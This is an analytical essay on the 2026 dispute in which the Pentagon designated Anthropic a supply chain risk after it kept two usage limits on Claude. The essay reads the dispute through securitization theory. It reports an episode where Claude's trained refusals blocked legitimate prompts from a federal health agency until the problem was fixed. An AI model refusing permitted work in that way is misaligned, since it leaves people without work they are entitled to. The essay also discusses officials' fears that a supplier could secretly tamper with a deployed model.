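# How governments come to treat AI developers' safety restrictions as a security threat

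## What restraint means, and what happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the United States government declared Anthropic, one of its own suppliers of artificial intelligence, a risk to national security. Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for its user. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused two, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's product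 endangers government systems. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that no American company had received that label before.

Anthropic said it refused for safety reasons. Officials answered that the refusal itself endangered soldiers and the country. Governments have had similar disputes before with makers of encryption software and phones.

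### Five kinds of restraint

Safety-motivated restraint is a developer's decision, for stated safety reasons, not to build, release or permit something it could. The definition uses stated reasons because outsiders can compare them with what the company did, but mostly can't find out its private motives.

A developer can decline to build, for instance by never training a model for a given purpose. It can also build a model and withhold it, or release it only to a few. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026 with Mythos, a new model that it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior officials. A developer can also hand the model over and restrict its use by contract. Under such a usage restriction, the customer promises not to use the model in certain ways, but the model remains as capable as before. Or the developer can train the model to refuse, so that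 it tends to decline certain requests whatever the contract allows. Finally, a developer can publicly promise to pause, meaning that it will stop training or deploying stronger systems if particular dangers appear before the protections against them do. Such a promise is a voluntary safety commitment, because no law requires the company to make or keep it.

The difference between a contract term and a trained refusal matters in the Anthropic case. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms. Lin found in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. But Anthropic also shapes the model's behaviour in training, and Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave weight to that in *Anthropic PBC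 v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a written "constitution" of general principles. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Lin described one such occasion from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security customers. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. So a trained refusal can obstruct a government user, even one whose purposes nobody doubts. The episode is weaker evidence about the two contract terms, which could not block anything by themselves.

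Restraint also differs from sabotage, boycotts and commercial withholding, though it can resemble them. Suppose a company sells an army a model that reads satellite photographs, and the contract forbids the army from letting the model pick targets unsupervised because it mistook buses for rocket launchers in tests. This is restraint, and the army knows about the limit before it signs. It would be sabotage if the company signed without conditions and secretly trained the model to misread the photographs, a boycott if it refused to sell the army anything because its owners opposed the war, and commercial withholding if it kept back its best version until the army paid double. In real cases, a company can have several reasons at once, and the customer hears only the ones it gives. An official who disbelieves the stated reason may see the same clause as an attempt to gain leverage, or as a sign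 that the supplier might turn to sabotage later.

### From classified networks to a designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses to analyse data. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Claude Gov could analyse Top Secret documents, and its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, according to the district court, the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

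The Pentagon appears to have had no objection to those terms at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. In its own announcement, Anthropic listed "strict usage policies", of the sort the military would soon ask it to drop, among the things that made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications".

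That request came in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause (officials also said "all lawful uses"), which would let the government, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. From 4 December until 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The district court found the exchange respectful throughout.

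The two sides came away from one meeting in those talks with very different impressions. Michael later declared that at the meeting, on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility. To an official picturing a missile in flight, it could just as easily sound like a private company asking for a place in the chain of command. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting such a role and wrote that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Michael and Amodei could both be describing the same offer accurately, because a rule about broad areas of use becomes an operational matter once somebody needs an exception in a hurry.

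### The two restrictions and the reasons for them

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic would not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. But he argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying Claude for them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said he had offered joint research to improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company had never tested Claude for either of the forbidden uses.

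Competitors' staff backed him on this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the court that existing systems cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their joint letter is expert opinion rather than test results, and Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as a rival. Still, people who build competing models had little commercial reason to say this.

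The surveillance restriction rested on two arguments. The first, again about reliability, was that Claude might collect far more information than its user intended and so break laws that protect civil liberties. The second applied even if Claude worked as intended. Under current law, Amodei wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI can assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

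That second argument makes it harder to call Anthropic's whole position a safety position. Amodei conceded that some of this surveillance may be legal today and argued that the law had fallen behind. An official can fairly reply that Congress should decide when the law needs changing, and that a supplier who writes the change into a contract has made a political decision for everyone. Pentagon officials made roughly this argument. In OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), they denied that the fight was about weapons or surveillance and said that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but still advised the company that its red lines "need some refinement".

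### January to March 2026

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for military AI, signed by Hegseth. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The department, he wrote, must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement appeared under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", in a section that also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'". The rest of the strategy focused on speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour follows human intentions).

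The memorandum named no company, but it changed the negotiation because any exception for Anthropic would now be an exception to a department-wide rule. It is also decent evidence that the Pentagon's demand was general policy and not devised to trap one supplier. It explains less of what followed, since Hegseth set out no penalty in it for suppliers who refused, and the ordinary result of failing to agree on terms is that there is no contract.

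Meanwhile, the argument became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he gave an interview to the *New York Times*. Reporters covered the talks using unnamed sources, and both Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise".

An Anthropic executive also commented to one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The D.C. Circuit gave the episode a lot of weight. In its view, a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Lin thought the episode showed little, because the record did not reveal what the executive's concern was, Michael pointed to nothing that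 Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. This is the closest either account comes to showing that the contract terms interfered with a real operation, and it rests on a remark that Michael reported second-hand.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. The fullest account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other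 agency, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help with the handover. He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Both descriptions can be true, because an army may fear a supplier precisely because it depends on the product. But the two remedies conflict, since one takes Claude out of military systems and the other keeps it there by force. An official who truly expected Anthropic to corrupt its software would be unlikely to choose the second.

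Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military. Hegseth went further than Trump by barring the US military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, though he also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

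The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next day, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth. One was under Section 3252, which concerns what an "adversary" may do to sensitive military systems, and the other was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which refers to "any person". Amodei pointed out that the Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning the letters arrived, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The district court found this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. A more charitable reading is that Michael was still trying to settle while his colleagues prepared for the talks to fail, though Hegseth had already signed by then.

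On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, because the two laws have separate routes of appeal. In August 2026 the district court ruled against the posts and the Section 3252 designation, partly because it found they were retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under FASCSA, but Anthropic asked for a rehearing and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

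The order of events does not settle whether officials found a danger in Anthropic's terms or made one out of its refusal. Claude Gov's terms were nearly a year old, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for classified work under them, before any official called them a threat. That counts against the idea that somebody discovered a danger in February. But by then Claude was, according to Anthropic's own complaint, "the only frontier AI model" on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a clause can matter much more once a military relies on the product than it did in a pilot project.

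## Securitization: how an issue becomes a security threat

Whether officials found a danger in Anthropic's terms or made one out of its refusal, they also had to get other people to treat it as a danger. Securitization theory, which comes from international relations, is about that step. Scholars have mostly applied it to migration, religion, the environment and disease.

In the late 1980s, according to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, most people assumed that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. Ole Wæver, a researcher at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, objected to both assumptions. The Cold War was ending, and many of his colleagues wanted to count pollution, poverty and migration as security problems too. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) worried that "security" would become another word for everything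 politically desirable, and that the label would give the state and its defence establishment a larger role in problems they might handle badly. So he asked what people are doing when they call something a matter of security.

He developed the answer into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional meaning of security as survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Other scholars call them and their followers the Copenhagen School.

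### The steps, with Covid-19 as the example

Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that does something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. Austin separated what a speaker does in speaking, such as warning someone, from the effect on the listener, who may or may not be alarmed. In Wæver's account, by calling something a matter of national security, a minister claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

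Securitization starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that claims an issue is a security threat. This can be a government, a bureaucracy, a lobbyist or a pressure group, though people are more used to hearing about security from the state. Baele and Thomson use the pandemic as their textbook case. One of their actors is the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who declared in March 2020 that France was "at war".

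The actor claims that something, here the virus, is an existential threat. Wæver used the term fairly strictly, for problems that, like the loss of a state's independence, would make every other question irrelevant if nobody dealt with them first. A bad harvest or a rise in burglary is serious but would not normally qualify.

The claim also needs a referent object, the thing the speaker says is in danger. Macron named "our fellow citizens and the Nation's cohesion". The speaker's choice of referent object can obscure who is really at risk. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of suicide bombing, which people often call a global threat although it worries some populations far more than others.

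The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. Macron asked his audience, the French public, to accept that the danger was real and that it justified extraordinary measures. These are actions that the normal rules would forbid or that the government would not normally dare to try. In the pandemic, they included curfews, lockdowns and an order by Donald Trump that put the production of medical supplies under the coordination of two cabinet secretaries.

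An audience is more likely to accept that an issue is a security threat if the speaker has authority or the threat resembles something people already fear. The Copenhagen School calls these circumstances facilitating conditions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, called his measures unprecedented since the Second World War, Trump invoked Pearl Harbor, and King Abdullah II of Jordan put on his military uniform. Each leader linked the virus to war, for which people already accepted emergency rule, although the link did not change how dangerous the virus was.

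Up to this point there has only been a securitizing move. Stritzel (2007) quotes Wæver and Buzan's definition of securitization as a *successful* speech act. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book's test for success, which is that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Lockdowns went into force in France and Britain, so the move succeeded there. Sweden faced the same virus but resisted the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility. This contrast supports Wæver's view that the nature of a threat does not determine how a country will treat it. It is weaker evidence that the speeches led people to accept the lockdowns, since frightened people might have accepted them without any talk of war.

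Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also put public issues on a scale. The state does not get involved in issues at one end. Politicized issues, in the middle, are those that governments debate, fund and regulate. Securitized issues, at the other end, are those that governments handle quickly and sometimes in breach of normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, pointed out that hardly anything belongs at the first end, because states regulate nearly everything. They reserved that end for matters that attract little attention and that specialists settle by consensus.

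### Desecuritization

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics, law or commerce. Wæver at first gave it more attention than securitization itself, and summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" His model was Cold War Europe. Eastern Europe's communist governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western politicians who favoured détente, a relaxation of tension, tried to remove that pretext. Willy Brandt, the West German leader, spoke of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". If the regimes felt less threatened, they would have fewer excuses for repression, and matters they had treated as threats to their existence could become subjects for negotiation.

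The language of security can also stop working suddenly. In earlier crises, a new leader in Eastern Europe could call for order to be restored and the ruling elite would support him. In 1989 nobody wanted to issue that call. Wæver describes this as a failed speech act and admits that it surprised him, although his own theory should have prepared him for it. A leader who invokes security risks losing authority if nobody follows.

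Wæver and his colleagues generally preferred desecuritization because they thought emergency treatment concentrates power in a few hands, narrows debate and tends to make conflicts worse. But they did not think securitization was always wrong, and much of the later argument has been about when it might be right.

### Who has to accept the claim

The audience is the least developed part of the original theory. In 1995 Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience no role. Three years later, he and his co-authors made securitization depend on the audience. Stritzel has argued that the theory therefore has two separate centres, the power of the words and a social process between speaker and listeners. Wæver accepted that "audience" needed a better definition.

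Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, proposed the best-known revision of the Copenhagen theory in 2005. He gave the audience an active part, so that a speaker succeeds by connecting with what listeners already feel, need and have experienced. In the Copenhagen version, the word "security" can change a situation by itself. Balzacq argued that the situation also affects who can use the word credibly and what listeners take it to mean. An analyst who follows him has to study the text of a speech and also find out who heard it and what had happened to them recently.

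There are usually several audiences, though. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that gives the actor the power to act. Their example is Paul Roe's work on Britain and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The prime minister, Tony Blair, never won the public's moral support, so anyone who looked only at opinion polls would have concluded that his move had failed. But Parliament gave him its formal agreement, and the invasion went ahead.

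I think this answers the objection for cases that involve a vote. It helps less where the law already lets an official act alone, because there is no moment of consent to observe. Acceptance may then just mean that subordinates carry out the order, other firms adjust to it and courts let it stand.

Some scholars prefer to keep the focus on the speaker. Vuori takes context seriously but keeps the speech-act reading, partly because it holds speakers responsible for talking in terms of security.

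### Securitization without speeches

Didier Bigo and other members of the Paris School study the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and the tools they use. They think this work often explains how an issue becomes a security threat better than dramatic speeches do. For example, if a border agency and a counterterrorism unit begin to share a database, staff may start to check asylum seekers and terrorism suspects with the same software and questions, even if no minister has declared asylum a threat. Bigo describes a "security continuum" in which officials have come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem. Balzacq similarly argued that linked databases in the European Union turned some officials who had other jobs into security professionals.

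The measures need not be exceptional either. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones in airports where states hold arriving foreigners. Governments often set up these zones through ordinary laws, even though they may look like emergency measures. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka conclude from her work that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has happened.

On this view, forms, vetting procedures and contract language are as important as speeches as evidence, so a document such as the Pentagon's order to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract deserves close reading. This view also helps explain how an issue can stay securitized for years after politicians have stopped talking about it. But the theory loses its clearest test. If securitization requires neither a speech nor a broken rule, an analyst can find it in almost any office that handles risk, unless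 there is evidence of how the office worked before.

### Technical experts and disasters that have not happened

In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde used computer security as an example of an attempted securitization that had made little progress. The Pentagon had warned that hackers could cripple vital infrastructure, but they judged that the warning had "no cascading effects on other security issues". By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the attempt had clearly succeeded. They pointed to a presidential commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, a national strategy for cyberspace in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia in 2008.

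They found three patterns that were especially strong in this field. In hypersecuritization, speakers describe a chain of disasters in which one damaged network brings down power, banking and transport together. No such disaster had happened, so sceptics could call the warnings exaggerated, but nobody could prove that one never would. In the second pattern, speakers draw on everyday experience. Someone who has suffered credit card fraud will more easily believe that a whole banking system could be attacked, and may also accept that careless computer users are part of the danger.

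The third pattern, technification, means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve. Most voters and politicians cannot check what computer scientists tell them, and military or commercial secrecy hides much of the evidence. Experts can therefore become securitizing actors while seeming apolitical. They may be right, but an audience's acceptance of a claim it cannot judge is poor evidence that the claim is true. Technical language can also conceal political choices about what to protect and who should bear the burden. In a dispute over what an AI model can safely do, both the company and the ministry can present the issue this way, because each employs engineers.

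Hansen and Nissenbaum add a warning about desecuritization. When politicians hand an issue to technicians, it has not returned to politics if nobody outside the technical staff can argue about it, even though the alarm may die down and the issue may seem back to normal.

Their main case is Estonia. In April and May 2007, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of a park in central Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, bringing down those of the president, parliament, news organisations and the two largest banks. The defence minister called it "a national security situation", and newspapers abroad wrote of the first war in cyberspace. But the audience Estonia most needed to persuade was NATO, which would not treat the attacks as grounds for invoking Article 5, its promise of collective defence. NATO instead sent a team of specialists, and over the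 next year it adopted a cyber defence policy and supported the new cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

Hansen and Nissenbaum call this at least a partial success. Estonia's officials had difficulty making their case because they could not trace the attacks to the Russian state and the damage was modest. As the *Daily Mail* put it, "in Estonia no one died". Securitization is a theory about persuasion, but evidence can still matter a great deal because a sceptical audience will ask for it.

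### Can almost any policy count?

Governments invoke danger so often that an analyst could describe most of what they do as securitization. Baele and Thomson report complaints that securitization has become a catch-all concept, and that it may be only a special case of framing theory, the study of how the presentation of an issue shapes opinion. They add that researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analysed. Baele and a co-author had already called methods "the Achilles' heel of securitisation studies". Researchers have also concentrated on cases where securitization succeeded, which makes success look more common than it probably is.

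A decent reply is that some researchers have looked for securitization and not found it. Christina Boswell argued that attempts to securitize migration in Europe had been less successful than other ways of framing it. Gallya Lahav and Marie Courtemanche found that whether people accepted migration as a threat depended on their ideology, and that large parts of the population did not accept it. The Estonian case is also mixed. So a study can find no securitization, as long as the researcher has decided beforehand what would count as a negative result.

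Roe argues that a parliament can debate calmly, follow every procedure and still vote for something violent, so harsh measures alone do not separate securitization from ordinary politics. Rita Floyd, a scholar of security and ethics, replies that a harmful policy is not securitization unless it involves a claim of threat.

### When the threat is real

A more basic complaint is that the theory gives no way to tell a real threat from an invented one. Wæver left this out deliberately because he wanted to study the effects of calling something a security threat. As a result, scholars who describe a securitization usually sound as though they are exposing a trick, but they seldom show that the danger was false or the response excessive. The criminologist Ian Loader calls this "critique by insinuation" and compares it to how sociologists write about moral panics.

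In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd accepts that people construct threats through speech but sees no reason to conclude that none of them are real. A highly lethal infectious disease would be dangerous whether or not any president declared war on it, and a government that declared an emergency over it would still be securitizing it. The term describes how people treat an issue, so a securitized issue can also be a real danger.

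Floyd then asks when securitization is morally permissible, and adapts her answer from just war theory. She requires an objective existential threat. The thing under threat must deserve protection, which for a political order means meeting the basic needs of its people and respecting those of outsiders. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and emergency measures must have a better chance of working than less harmful alternatives. Once the measures are in place, officials must aim them only at the threat, do as little harm as they can and respect certain human rights.

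A real threat is therefore necessary for Floyd but not sufficient. A government could face a deadly epidemic and still fail her test by using it as a pretext, for example to ban opposition rallies long after infections had fallen. When a case passes, she holds that officials may securitize, but that they are obliged to only if ordinary politics has already failed to deal with the threat. They must also desecuritize once the threat is gone, or immediately if they had no just cause to begin with.

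Loader doubts that officials in an emergency would stop to consult such criteria, and expects many of them to deny that they are securitizing anything. Floyd accepts that lack of time is a real difficulty. In the same symposium, Roe objects that Floyd treats security as if it always meant eliminating an enemy. He imagines a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police could arrest them, householders could fit alarms, or the city could open youth centres that lead to jobs. An army worried by a supplier's terms could likewise punish the supplier, buy from a second one as well, or negotiate different terms. Floyd agrees that the milder responses need an ethics of their own, but says she started with the harshest because they are the hardest to justify.

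### A checklist for ruling cases out

Floyd also points out that securitization, unlike war, has no clear-cut meaning. Anyone who applies the word should therefore say what would make them withdraw it. The signs of securitization below are based on the Copenhagen definition and criticisms of it. They do not include whether the threat is real or whether the speaker believes in it, because a false or cynical claim can still succeed.

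A case does not count as securitization if any of these is true:

1. Nobody claims that the survival or basic functioning of anything is at stake. Officials may complain about price, delay, arrogance or disloyalty, but they name no referent object in serious danger.
2. Officials ask for no exception to the normal rules. They change supplier, let a contract lapse or send a bill through the usual debate.
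3. Records show that the measure was already on its way, for other reasons, before anyone called the issue a threat.
4. The audience that has to permit the measure or carry it out refuses. Legislators vote it down, a court blocks it, or agencies ignore it. This is a failed move, or a partial success if some of the measure survives.
5. People comply but reject the claim. If they say openly that they see no danger and are obeying to avoid a penalty, then coercion explains the result better than persuasion does.
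6. The parties go on bargaining over the issue as they did before. If they stopped for a time and then resumed, it may be a case of desecuritization.

The Paris School's version of securitization requires neither a speech nor an exceptional measure, so the check is whether routines changed. If the same staff still ask the same questions and use the same forms and contract terms, the issue has not been securitized in this sense.

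## How officials described Anthropic's refusal as a threat

Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, three officials explained in writing why they considered Anthropic a danger to the country. Trump and Hegseth did so in social media posts. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with the company for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page memorandum that went to Hegseth with the formal recommendation to designate it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in its August ruling and quoted long passages of the memorandum. Each official made a securitizing move, but they described different threats.

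| | Trump's post, 27 February | Hegseth's post, 27 February | Michael's memorandum, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The president, as commander-in-chief | The head of the Pentagon | The Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic |
| Referent object | American lives, the troops, national security | Troops' lives and readiness, and command of the armed forces | Military operations under way and the people fighting in them |
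| Threat | A company forces the military to obey its terms of service | A company seizes a veto over operations | A hostile supplier disables or alters Claude |
| Measure | Every agency stops using Anthropic's products | Designation, and a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | A finding that Anthropic meets the legal definition of a supply chain risk |

### The two posts

In one sentence of his post, Trump wrote that Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives, troops and national security at risk, and he did not explain how. He may have meant that Claude could be unavailable or refuse a request when soldiers needed it, but in the next paragraph he wrote of the company's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". If the military did not need Claude, it is hard to see how limits on Claude could endanger it. Most of the post is about who is in charge. Trump also threatened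 "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic failed to help during the six-month phase-out.

Hegseth was more specific, writing that the company's "true objective" was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". That comes closer to an existential threat in Wæver's strict sense, since command of its own army is basic to a state, but a veto over two kinds of use falls well short of taking that command away. Much of the rest of his post is complaint about "arrogance and betrayal", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". These complaints would not amount to securitization by themselves, but Hegseth did claim a threat, because he also wrote that the lives of troops on the battlefield were at stake.

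The measures were exceptional too. The Pentagon used a power that Congress had written with foreign saboteurs in mind, when it could have dropped the contract or followed the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor, which gives the company notice first. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, pointed out that the administration had in effect declared Anthropic a greater threat than DeepSeek or any other Chinese AI developer. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went further, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it.

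It is harder to say whether the measure was already under way before anyone called Anthropic a threat. If it was, the case would not count as securitization. Hegseth's January strategy meant Anthropic would probably lose its Pentagon work if it kept its restrictions. He then threatened the designation itself on 24 February. According to the district court, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March. The only earlier document officials offered in support was a contractor's "due diligence" report dated 26 February, and Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks they later cited.

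Hegseth chose the penalty before his staff documented the danger. That sequence nearly rules out securitization, but the term still applies because threatening to designate Anthropic meant threatening to call it a danger.

### How a negotiation became a threat in Michael's memorandum

Michael described a risk that grew out of a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". In his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and again when the company asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In the last weeks of the talks, he wrote, Anthropic used the negotiations for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, a use he said the existing contract clearly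 permitted. By then, he concluded, the company had become an "unacceptable national security threat".

At each of these steps, Michael judged Anthropic's intentions to be more hostile because of something its people had demanded, said or asked. Neither Claude nor what Anthropic could do to it had changed. A security official can legitimately assess a supplier's intentions, since a supplier with privileged access to a system is more dangerous if it is hostile. But to show that Anthropic was a threat, Michael also had to show that it had a means of doing harm. He said it could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, a claim the government later stopped defending.

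Michael also treated the contract terms both as a threat in themselves and as evidence of another threat. He wrote that by restricting lawful operations, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Elsewhere he took the terms as evidence that the company might secretly tamper with its model if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon could see the restrictions and avoid them by refusing to sign, but tampering would be hidden, and a signed contract would not prevent it.

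Michael's steps are also out of order. He later said the "approval role" referred to the meeting of 4 December, near the start of the talks. The questioned operation may have been early too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that, according to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If that was the operation, the event Michael put last came weeks before most of the public quarrel. He may have been ranking the events by seriousness, but anyone who took his list as a timeline would think Anthropic had become steadily more hostile until the Pentagon had to act.

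Pentagon rules assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganisation had given the job to his office, so one party to the dispute decided whether the dispute had become a threat. His memorandum cannot have persuaded Hegseth, who had ended his post three days earlier with "This decision is final", but it could still persuade Congress and the courts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) describes a notice in which Hegseth told lawmakers that the designation was "necessary to protect our national security". Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

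The government gave its fullest defence of this reasoning at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, said that Anthropic's actions mattered more together than separately. The company had refused the Pentagon's terms, publicised the talks and questioned an operation. "Why would you ask the question?" Harlow said of the last. He argued that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent, and that Anthropic's actions bore on whether it saw itself as a partner or an adversary. An army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets its specifications, he said, but it cannot do this with an AI model, so it has to trust the supplier to disclose what is inside. This argument is better than the one in either post, and it rests almost entirely on distrust.

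### Did officials believe it?

The answer affects whether the measures were justified, because sincere intention is one of Floyd's conditions, but it does not determine whether this was securitization.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep Claude in military systems. This is the earliest evidence that officials did not sincerely see the company as a security threat. Perhaps he meant only to show that he had several ways to win, but then the designation would also have been a bargaining tool, at least on 24 February.

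Claude was to remain in service for six more months after the designation. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that the military was still using it in the war on Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. At a panel that month, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the designation contradictory because of this continued use (Broadband Breakfast, *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'*, 2026). A CNBC host asked Michael why, if the risk was real, he would not remove Claude immediately. According to Gizmodo, Michael answered that the measure was not punitive and that Claude was too deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems to remove overnight.

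That is a fair answer about the difficulty of removing Claude, but it doesn't explain why officials would denounce Anthropic in public when, by their own account, it could do the most harm. If Michael thought a hostile company could switch Claude off during an operation, provoking Anthropic on the eve of a war was reckless. Trump's threat of criminal consequences might have been meant to deter sabotage, but neither he nor Hegseth mentioned sabotage.

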